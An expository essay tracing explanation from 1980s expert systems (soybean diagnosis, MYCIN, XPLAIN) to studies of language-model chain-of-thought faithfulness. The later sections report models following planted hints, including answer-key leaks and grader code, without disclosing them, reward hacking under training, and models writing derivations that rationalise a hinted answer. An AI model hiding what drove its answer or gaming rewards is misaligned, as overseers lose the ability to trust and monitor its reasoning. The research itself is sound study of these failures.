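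The test covered 15 soybean diseases, including diaporthe stem canker and frog eye leaf spot. The researchers recorded 35 descriptors for each plant, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any sores on the stem. The program learned its rules from 290 plants, and the researchers then tested both those rules and the experts' rules on 340 others. According to *Simple data mining examples and datasets* (Chakrabarti, 2009), the researchers had deliberately picked training plants that differed a good deal from one another, which probably taught the program more than 290 random plants would have.

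### One rule of each kind

To get the stated rules, the researchers asked plant pathologists how they made diagnoses and translated the answers into a scoring system. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, describe the resulting expert system, PLANT/ds, which by then covered 17 diseases. Its stated rule for powdery mildew has two parts:

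- significant signs: it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface
- confirming signs: rainfall is below normal, and the temperature is normal or higher

In the simplest case, a condition scores 1 if the plant meets it and 0 if not. The program averages the scores within each part, then weights the significant signs at 80 per cent and the confirming signs at 20 per cent. Suppose a plant has mildew on top of its leaves in August, when rainfall and temperature are both normal. It scores (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. The program ignores scores below 0.65, puts the highest-scoring disease first, and lists any other within 0.2 of it as an alternative.

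The learning program, AQ11, derived its rules from diagnosed plants without needing anyone to explain the diagnoses. To learn a rule for purple seed stain, for example, it took one plant with the disease and searched for a set of conditions that this plant met and no plant with a different disease met. It then set aside all the purple-seed-stain plants that met those conditions and repeated the process with one of the others, until none remained. Under the resulting rule, a plant has purple seed stain if it meets either of two sets of conditions. One set has eight conditions, including normal plant height and discoloured seeds. The other has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size.

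A pathologist describing purple seed stain would almost certainly mention the colour of the seeds. The shorter rule presumably works because no other disease in the training data combines its three conditions. It therefore distinguishes these particular diseases well, but it could easily fail on a disease absent from that data.

The learned rules did much better on the 340 test plants:

| | Pathologists' rules | Learned rules |
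|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The pathologists' rules failed to rank the right disease first for about 96 plants, and the learned rules failed for about eight. The learned rules did better on every measure, though the result of such a comparison can depend on the measure used. When Ben-David later compared an expert system with learned models for credit scoring, the result varied a great deal with the definition of accuracy.

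### How much was lost in translation

For a quarter of the test plants, the pathologists' rules listed the right disease but ranked another one above it. The ranking depended on scores, and some of the numbers behind those scores came from the builders, who had assumed the 80/20 split. In one example, they turn "less likely" into 0.8 and "quite unlikely" into 0.2, although 0.8 is rather high for "less likely".

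The scoring could contradict the rule it was meant to express. Michalski and colleagues write that if any significant sign of downy mildew is missing, the problem is probably something else. One of those signs is mildew on the underside of the leaves. Yet in their worked example, a plant with mildew only on top scores 0.79 for downy mildew, because the program averages the significant signs and the plant has the others. The program would therefore list downy mildew as an alternative to powdery mildew.

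A more literal translation might not have done better, though. The builders also tried stricter schemes, in which one missing sign lowers the whole score, and found that averaging worked best. *PLANT/ds Revisited* (Uhrik, 1982) found that the program also handled incomplete data poorly, but this affected both sets of rules.

Some of the stated rules may also have been wrong. In 1990, Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham began checking the published results against the surviving data, now called the *Large Soybean Database* (1988). *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) describes problems with two of the pathologists' rules. Their rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test plants with that disease had received above-normal rainfall.

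In the other case, the problem may be in the data. The pathologists' rule for phyllosticta leaf spot required normal or heavier rainfall, and the learned rule required normal or lighter rainfall. The surviving test plants fit the learned rule, but 17 plants in a separate file that Michalski supplied fit the pathologists' rule.

Edwards also found 144 plants whose stems were recorded as both normal and fallen over, apparently because someone had swapped "yes" and "no". Correcting the contradictions barely changed Edwards's own analysis. More worryingly, Edwards could not reproduce the published scores by hand, even for a simple rule, and suspected that the original researchers had used different data.

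The two doubtful rainfall conditions cannot explain most of the gap, since the two diseases account for only 20 of the 340 test plants. A second draft of the rules might have closed more of it. *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with 376 test plants. Rules from Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, were 83 per cent accurate, while the learned rules got only one plant wrong. Jacobsen then worked hard on his rules, with the computer's help, and reached 93 per cent. That removed more than half of his errors, but if he was correcting mistakes on the same test plants, some of the improvement might not carry over to new ones.

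Michie adds that Jacobsen gave up his own rules and used the learned ones as his reference from then on. Chakrabarti repeats the story but qualifies it with "allegedly". Michie had a stake in the success of rule learning, since his laboratory had developed a rule-learning program that was on sale as Expert-Ease.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the researchers had given AQ11 background knowledge from experts, so the study compared rules stated by experts to rules learned from cases with some expert help.

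The experiment is still good evidence that rules stated by experts can perform worse than rules learned from cases. It is much weaker evidence that the pathologists misdescribed their own thinking, because the learned rules could diagnose more accurately than a pathologist's method even if he described it perfectly.

### Testing people's rules against their own decisions

Chakrabarti writes that the pathologist the researchers interviewed had also diagnosed the plants. If so, his rules often failed to reproduce his own diagnoses, which would suggest that they misdescribed how he made them. But he may have noticed features of the plants that the 35 descriptors left out, and the numbers were still the builders' choice.

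Ben-David and Mandel ran an experiment without these complications. Business students graded up to 100 imaginary lecturers, knowing only each one's scores on four qualities, such as the ability to interest students. They then wrote rules meant to reproduce their grades. The researchers fitted several models to 70 per cent of each student's grades and tested the models and the student's rules on the rest.

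The students' rules had an average squared error of 1.27, against 0.53 for a regression (a formula that gives each quality a weight and adds up the results) and 0.32 for a neural network. Ben-David and Mandel seem to have divided totals for 14 students by 15, which makes all these averages slightly too low but doesn't affect the comparison. The regression predicted better than the student's own rules for 13 of the 14 students. The students' rules also did worse than giving every lecturer the average grade, which would have produced an error of about 1, judging by the spread of the grades.

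The rules may have done badly partly because of their format. The researchers had recommended if-then rules, and the students wrote about 13 on average to cover 625 possible lecturers (four qualities with five possible scores each). A student who graded by roughly adding up the four scores might have known this and still written bad rules. The rules were also first drafts by volunteers, and only 14 of the 39 students who graded the lecturers finished a set they were satisfied with.

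### Stated weights and fitted weights

Psychologists who study judgment can ask people how much weight they give each factor instead of asking for if-then rules. In a method called policy capturing, a judge rates many cases, and the psychologists fit a regression to the ratings. They then compare the fitted weights with the weights the judge states.

Here is an invented example. Leila is looking for a flat and rates eight of them out of 100:

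| | Near work | Far from work |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, large | 80 | 75 |
| Cheap, small | 70 | 65 |
| Expensive, large | 45 | 40 |
| Expensive, small | 35 | 30 |

The cheap flats average 72.5 and the expensive ones 37.5, so a low rent adds 35 points. By the same calculation, size adds 10 points and a short journey adds 5. Her fitted weights are therefore 70 per cent for rent, 20 for size and 10 for distance.

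Leila, however, says that rent counts for 40 per cent, and size and distance from work for 30 each. Those weights would give 60 to an expensive flat that is large and near work, and 40 to a cheap one that is small and far away. But she gave the expensive flat 45 and the cheap one 65.

In *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed research of this kind and found that judges tended to make Leila's mistake of overestimating the weight they gave to minor factors and underestimating how much they relied on a few major ones. Michie noticed something similar in experts, who commonly named measurements that a learned rule didn't need. The psychologist Roger Shepard had suggested in 1964 that people make this mistake because they remember having considered each factor at some point, but don't notice that they rarely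 consider more than one or two at once.

Fitted weights can mislead too. If all the flats Leila saw had cost about the same, rent would have had little effect on her ratings, however much she cared about it. If the cheap flats had all been small, a regression could not have separated the effects of rent and size. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the cases themselves, as in the example, but they must still assume the judge would treat real flats the same way.

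People may also know more about the weights they give different factors than they can put into numbers. In 1989 Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that many students could pick out their own judgment policy from a set that included other people's. Researchers can test language models more strictly, because they can train a model to have particular preference weights and then ask it to report them.

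Even a formula that reproduces every decision a person made may not describe how they made them. Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each marked "yes" if it lay on the line X = Y and "no" if it didn't. The obvious rule is to check whether the two numbers are equal. Expert-Ease instead produced a series of cut-offs that divided the graph into "yes" and "no" areas. If a person had sorted the points by checking whether the numbers were equal, and said so, they would have been telling the truth, and the learned rule would have misdescribed their method.

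### "How we think we think"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on programs that learn from reward, made a much broader case against hand-built knowledge in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building in "how we think we think" helps at first but eventually loses to learning and search, which keep improving as computing gets cheaper. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Language models have since strengthened his case by learning most of their grammar and medical knowledge from text rather than from rules developers wrote.

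Sutton's examples are about performance, although his phrase suggests that people are wrong about how they think. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Kasparov's loss doesn't show that he was wrong about how he thought.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in a different part of the work. For example, designers build image-recognition networks to treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture, and people collect and label the training images. Brooks also objected to the cost of the computing.

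AQ11 depended on people in a similar way. It could learn that mildew on the upper surface of a leaf mattered, but only because someone had decided to record which side the mildew was on. Michie, though enthusiastic about learned rules, knew of no source for such decisions except a specialist. But a pathologist can know which side of the leaf to look at without knowing how he reaches a diagnosis.

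## MYCIN and the programs that explained their own conclusions

Unlike a pathologist, who has no record of the steps that led to a diagnosis, MYCIN recorded every rule it tried during a consultation and whether the rule had succeeded. Doctors could type questions about the advice, and the program composed its replies from this record. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, who describe the method in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (1977), expected doctors to accept advice more readily if the program could explain it. The replies described the program's own reasoning, which did not have to match any doctor's.

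### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying which bacteria might be causing a patient's meningitis. It looked up the rules that drew conclusions about the goal and tried them one at a time. When a rule had a condition that MYCIN had not yet settled, settling it became a new goal, which the program pursued by trying other rules or asking the doctor.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, prints two of the rules about meningitis. Slightly shortened, they are:

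- **Rule 535:** if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).
- **Rule 543:** if the patient is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) or either of two other bacteria.

Both rules also require that the meningitis is bacterial and that the evidence is only circumstantial, meaning it does not come from laboratory observation of the bacteria. The numbers in brackets are certainty factors, which run from 0 (no support) to 1 (certainty) for evidence in favour of a conclusion.

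Suppose a doctor consults MYCIN about a 50-year-old man with bacterial meningitis. The program tries Rule 535 and prompts her to say whether the man is an alcoholic. She types WHY. MYCIN looks up the current rule and its goal, then prints the goal, the conditions it has already established and the rest of the rule. She can see that her answer affects the certainty the program assigns to the two bacteria named in the rule. She answers yes, which gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.2.

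MYCIN next tries Rule 543 and establishes that the man is taking corticosteroids. When two rules support the same conclusion, the program combines their certainty factors with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Here that gives 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.52. The first rule leaves the total 0.8 short of certainty, and the second closes 40 per cent of that gap. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 is also 0.52. If the doctor asks how MYCIN arrived at *E. coli*, it lists both rules with the running total after each, 0.2 and then 0.52.

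Doctors could also repeat WHY to move up the chain of goals. In a consultation that Clancey prints, the program's question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The first WHY showed that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The second showed that knowing that would help determine whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and the third led to Rule 543. HOW moved down from a conclusion to whatever supported it. In one exchange that Scott and colleagues print, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question.

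### Faithful by construction

MYCIN's builders wrote its rules with a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had an English template with blanks. To explain a rule, the program filled in the blanks from the rule. If someone had changed the 0.4 in Rule 543 to 0.6, both the advice and the explanation would have changed.

A simpler approach is to write an explanatory sentence for each part of a program in advance. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, calls this "canned text". But if a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the sentence, the explanation may no longer describe what the program does.

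MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they came from the same rules and record as its answers. A doctor could find out whether Rule 543 had affected a diagnosis by asking the program, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had needed an experiment to show that the position of the stockings affected shoppers' choices.

The guarantee did not cover the whole program, though. Scott and colleagues built their own knowledge of the code that decided when to try each rule into the explanation routines. The routines did not generate explanations from that code itself, so a later change to it could have made some explanations false. MYCIN also used ordinary code to choose drugs at first, and it could not justify those choices the way it justified a diagnosis.

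### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that by April he had written an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

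The reason is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this information, so it could print the rule but not justify it. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child, blackened teeth may be acceptable. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule that prescribes two antibiotics together without mentioning that each strengthens the other's effect.

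The certainty factors also did not show the reasons behind them. According to Clancey, they generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* might therefore partly reflect the danger of missing it, but a doctor could not tell how much. Alcoholism and corticosteroids can both weaken the body's defences, but neither rule mentions this, so the doctor also could not tell whether the 0.52 counted that effect twice.

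Doctors may not have had these reasons in mind either. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey thought they skipped the intermediate steps because these rarely change between patients. So the tetracycline rule may have been a fair record of how doctors prescribe, even though it was a poor explanation of why they should prescribe that way.

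The order of conditions within a rule also reflected knowledge that the rule didn't state. Rule 535 checked the patient's age before asking about alcoholism so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a six-year-old was an alcoholic, but the printed rule listed age and alcoholism as two conditions of the same kind. The order of the rules themselves had no medical purpose. MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered them. A student watching a consultation might look for a medical reason why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before corticosteroids, but it did so only because it tried rule 535 before rule 543.

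Clancey discovered these gaps while trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. When he and his colleagues later rebuilt the rules to make the strategy explicit, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the conditions were for.

MYCIN's explanations were therefore faithful but incomplete, since they left out the reasons for the rules and for their order. But an explanation can always go further. The drug blackens teeth because it binds to growing bone, and explaining the binding soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because they already know why black teeth are undesirable. How complete an explanation has to be depends on what the listener already knows and what they want to do with it.

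### XPLAIN kept the reasons behind the rules

William Swartout worked on an MIT program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not much larger than its effective one. An early version of the program generated explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, it printed that it had removed myxedema from "the degradable conditions".

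The explanation was faithful because it described what the program had done, but that step was record-keeping and had no medical meaning. The only indication that the dose was going down was a "factor of reduction" that was now 0.67, so a physician could have read every line without understanding what was happening to the patient's dose.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in digitalis. Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could not have explained this, because its programmers had relied on such facts when writing the code but had not included them in it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

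*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a program that wrote the digitalis advisor and recorded its reasons. Swartout gave the program two kinds of knowledge. The first was a set of facts about causes. For example, low potassium in the blood, high calcium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm.

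The second was a set of general principles for treatment. One was that a patient should get less of a drug if something about the patient adds to the drug's harmful effects. XPLAIN searched the facts for everything that fitted this principle. It found low potassium, high calcium and damaged heart muscle, and wrote a step for each, such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose". It stored each step with the facts and the principle that had led to it.

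When the finished advisor asked for a patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", it printed the causal chain from low potassium to a dangerous heart rhythm. It added that digitalis contributes to the same problem, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the doctor then asked the same question about calcium, it gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium. The explanation was easier for a physician to understand partly because it left out the record-keeping steps, which Swartout had marked as being of interest only to programmers.

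Having to supply reasons also exposed an error in the old program, which had treated myxedema as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not meet XPLAIN's requirement that such a condition add to the drug's effect on the heart. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows how fast the kidneys remove digitalis, so the drug accumulates. The old program's explanation had described the mistaken step accurately but gave no sign that it was wrong.

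XPLAIN could not justify everything. In one example, the advisor reduced a dose from 0.25 to 0.20 by multiplying it by 0.8 because of high calcium. The stored reasons explained why the dose should fall, but the developer supplied such constants, so XPLAIN apparently had no reason for using 0.8 instead of 0.7. Swartout also supplied the treatment principles, which XPLAIN could apply but not justify.

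Its reasons accurately recorded how the advisor came to be written, but not how it ran. The finished advisor checked the potassium level and adjusted the dose without working through the effects on the heart again. It would have recommended the same dose if someone had deleted the stored reasons.

### Explanations built separately from the reasoning

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that a trace of a program's steps is far better suited to the engineers who maintain the program than to the people who use it. They thought a useful explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add other information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem. Their method left the expert system unchanged and, after it had finished, built a chain of causes from the data to the conclusion.

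Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes a program's line of reasoning from its line of explanation, which takes some points from the reasoning and connects them plausibly. This separation lets engineers choose whatever method solves the problem best, even if users could not follow it, and have the explainer present a simpler one. Wick also thought that a program might learn something by explaining, as people do when they describe a problem to a colleague and notice what they have missed.

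His other argument was that human experts already explain themselves this way. Citing Ericsson and Simon, he wrote that experts remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from sources such as textbooks. He suggested that this freedom may partly explain why human explanations are so good. Such explanations may well be good for teaching, but Ericsson and Simon regarded the filling-in as a source of error in reports of thinking. The people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had not actually chosen also gave good explanations.

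In some later work, explanations depended even less on how the program had reached its conclusions. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describe a tool that explains plans without using the program's trace. When a user questions part of a plan for machining a component, the tool reconstructs lines of reasoning that might justify it. This is reasonable if the user wants to know whether the plan is good, since an engineer can check the justification against what she knows about lathes, but the justification tells her little about why the program produced that plan.

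MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to patients under 8. "The patient is under 8" is therefore a faithful but incomplete explanation of why it withheld the drug. "Tetracycline blackens growing teeth" is medically correct and easier to understand, but it doesn't faithfully describe MYCIN's reasoning, because the program had no information about teeth. An explanation that covered the rule, its place in the order and the chemistry would be more complete, but few doctors would read all of it.

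Suppose someone had typed 80 instead of 8 as the rule's age cutoff, so that MYCIN withheld tetracycline from a 40-year-old. A separate explainer could not cite growing teeth, but it might cite tetracycline's tendency to upset the stomach. The doctor would find that reason sensible and perhaps choose another drug, whereas the printed rule would have exposed the typing error immediately.

This is also a problem for Wick's suggestion that a program could raise its confidence in a hypothesis when a reconstructive explainer finds several ways to support it. The added confidence would be justified only if the explainer often failed to find support for wrong hypotheses, and an explainer designed to find plausible connections may not fail often enough.

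An expert system can explain its conclusions with a readable account for the doctor and a trace for whoever is debugging it. A language model can also produce a readable account after the fact, but no one can simply print its activations and read them as a trace.

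## Hidden hints: testing whether a chain of thought names what changed the answer

Researchers can change one thing in a question, give it to a language model again and see whether the answer changes, though they can't read the model's reasons the way a doctor could read MYCIN's rules. Nisbett and Wilson could not run this test on a shopper who had already picked a pair of stockings.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. Researchers start a new run and add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the hint probably made the difference. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it gives the professor's view as a reason for choosing D or only works through some chemistry. They repeat this with hundreds of questions and, among the answers that switched to the hinted option, count how many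 chains of thought mention the hint.

### Allowing for random switches

A model may also switch answers by chance, because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It put 198 hard science questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint that pointed to the right answer but had no effect, those 16 answers would have looked like hint-following, and their chains of thought would have failed the test for not mentioning the hint.

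Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study from Anthropic, adjusted their score for such switches. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, restate it as:

score = min(m / α, 1)

Here m is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint, and α is the estimated share of switches that the hint caused. The estimate assumes that a random switch is equally likely to land on any other option, so switches to unhinted options show how many switches to the hinted option to expect by chance.

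In an invented example, a model answers 100 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to an option it did not choose. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 8, an average of 4 per option. So about 4 of the 40 switches to the hinted option were probably random, and α is 36/40, or 0.9. If 9 of the 40 chains of thought for those switches mention the hint, m is 9/40, or 0.225, and the score is 0.225/0.9 = 0.25. This is the same as dividing the 9 mentions by 36 instead of 40.

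METR points out that a model may have ruled out some options before it guesses. If the model in the example had often narrowed the options to its first answer and the hinted one, almost all of its random switches would be to the hinted answer. The estimate of α would then be too high and the score too low. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, since a model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

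### Patterns, stereotypes and planted answers

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, just as the shoppers who chose stockings by position had not mentioned position. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models still wrote a detailed argument for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

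Stereotypes can have the same effect. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 per cent of runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 per cent. One explanation for the first choice cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and one for the second cited the older candidate's experience. None of the explanations gave gender as a reason.

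Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six types of hint: an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, a visual pattern, a tag containing the answer, code from a supposed automatic grader, and a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

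They also trained a model further by rewarding correct answers. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, this raised the rate modestly and then stopped helping. The result was worse when training rewarded the use of hints, a form of reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developers did not intend). The model came to rely on the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes something similar in arithmetic problems with a hint that was apparently right about three-quarters of the time. As training went on, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. This is not very surprising, because a reward that depends only on the answer does not reward the model for writing down where the answer came from.

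### Rates for newer models

Young ran the test with 498 questions on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, and the share that did ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to this share.

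These rates look much better than the 2025 ones, but DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the company hosting the model may have updated it. His two ways of judging the same text also disagreed:

| Hint | What the prompt claims about the answer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three other models |
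|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | It is in a tag marked as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

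The keyword search passed any chain of thought containing a phrase such as "professor believes", while Claude judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but then claims to work out D independently could pass the keyword search and fail Claude's review. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh (68.3 per cent) under one judge and first (98.9 per cent) under the other.

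Young also seems not to have corrected for random switches. The consistency hint changed the fewest answers of the five hints in the table, so chance probably accounts for a larger share of its switches. This may partly explain why its rate is so low.

Luo and colleagues did use Chen's corrected score, on two small models and with milder hints, such as a user saying which option they like. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.12, no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion and go by the evidence lowered the scores to 0.019 and 0, meaning that the models almost never mentioned the opinion when it still changed an answer.

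The most recent results that include leading commercial models come from Dhoot, Hao and Roe's *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). The researchers gave each of 11 models 60 science questions that it could usually answer, with a wrong answer planted in a tag as a hint. Each model's score was how often it followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. All 11 scores were above zero, ranging from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models that followed hints more often were not generally more likely to leave them unmentioned. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, followed hints most often but ranked in the middle for failing to mention them.

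Dhoot and colleagues also tested copies of OLMo-3 saved at successive stages of training, using a different set of questions. After training on example answers, the model followed 19 per cent of hints, and its chain of thought left out the hint in 43 per cent of those cases. The chains of thought often described the conflict openly, and one ended "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". The next stage trained the model on which of two answers people or other models preferred. It then followed only 15 per cent of hints but left out the hint in 57 per cent of those cases, and it tended to rework the problem until the hinted answer seemed to be its own conclusion. The result comes from one model family, but it suggests that training can make a model harder to mislead while making its explanations less candid.

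A chain of thought may name the hint without saying that it affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, as hints and checked whether models explicitly stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models did so less often when the preference appeared in retrieved material, such as an email, than when the same text was in the user's message, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also did so less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Most hint tests state the hint plainly in the prompt, so they may overstate how much a model would disclose while working through someone's files.

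### The case that a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues use results like these to argue that a chain of thought, without further checks, does not explain a model's answer. They set four criteria for a faithful chain of thought. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm.

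- **Causal relevance:** each step affects the answer. If someone changes 13 to 16 in the text and the model still answers 30, that step was doing nothing.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model silently copies the 32, its work on the third side did not decide the answer.
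- **Completeness:** the text discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. The second position is better. MYCIN's printed rule was useful for finding a mistyped age limit because it reproduced the mistake.

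Hint tests mostly bear on dependence and completeness, but other evidence shows that the written steps can differ from the calculation the model performed. Models sometimes write one value and use another in the next step without comment, for example giving a triangle's third side as 16 and then using 13, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text. Researchers also gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. When they traced its activations, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

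Barez and colleagues think the design of language models makes such gaps likely. A model's layers can compute an answer by several routes at once, while a chain of thought must present one sequence of steps. For example, a model can produce the square root of 144 both from memory and by calculation, so deleting the calculation from the text may leave the answer unchanged.

One study measured how much researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations, using 1,000 papers on the subject from April 2024 to June 2025. GPT-4o read extracts from each paper and sorted it into one of five levels of reliance. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40 per cent for medical papers (14 of 35) and 38 per cent for papers on autonomous systems (14 of 37).

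These figures depend a good deal on how the papers were sorted. An earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 papers in 1,000 and put autonomous systems at 63 per cent (17 of 27). In both versions a substantial minority of papers rely on the assumption, but the percentages for individual fields are rough.

People rationalise too, as the swapped photographs showed, so one could object that it is unfair to expect more of a model. Barez and colleagues reply that we can check people's accounts in important matters against documents and other evidence, that training can teach models to hide things, and that developers are free to examine a model's activations. They accept the use of chains of thought but recommend testing them for faithfulness and publishing the result alongside any claim that they explain a model's answers.

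### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) accept that hint tests are useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence, but they deny that a chain of thought is unfaithful because it leaves out the hint. They argue that a short text can't list everything that went into an answer, so it may be an incomplete account of real reasoning.

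They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models didn't mention the hint in their chains of thought for at least 80 per cent of the answers it had changed. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots to see whether the models needed them. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one setting.

In another experiment, they took a chain of thought that a model had written after seeing the hint but that never mentioned the hint, and placed it after the original question with no hint. This raised the probability of the hinted answer, so the hint had worked partly through the text, and the model had not simply added the text to an answer it had already fixed.

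That corrects the claim that such text is all rationalisation after the fact, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads the text to learn why the model answered D. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a slanted argument about chemistry, and the argument leads it to D, the text has helped cause the answer, but the reader will still think the model chose D because of the chemistry.

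Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that models leave hints out for lack of space. They ran each question 128 times and estimated the chance that a model would mention the hint in at least one of several switched answers. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 answers when the hint was the professor's opinion. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra runs barely raised this chance for the three small models.

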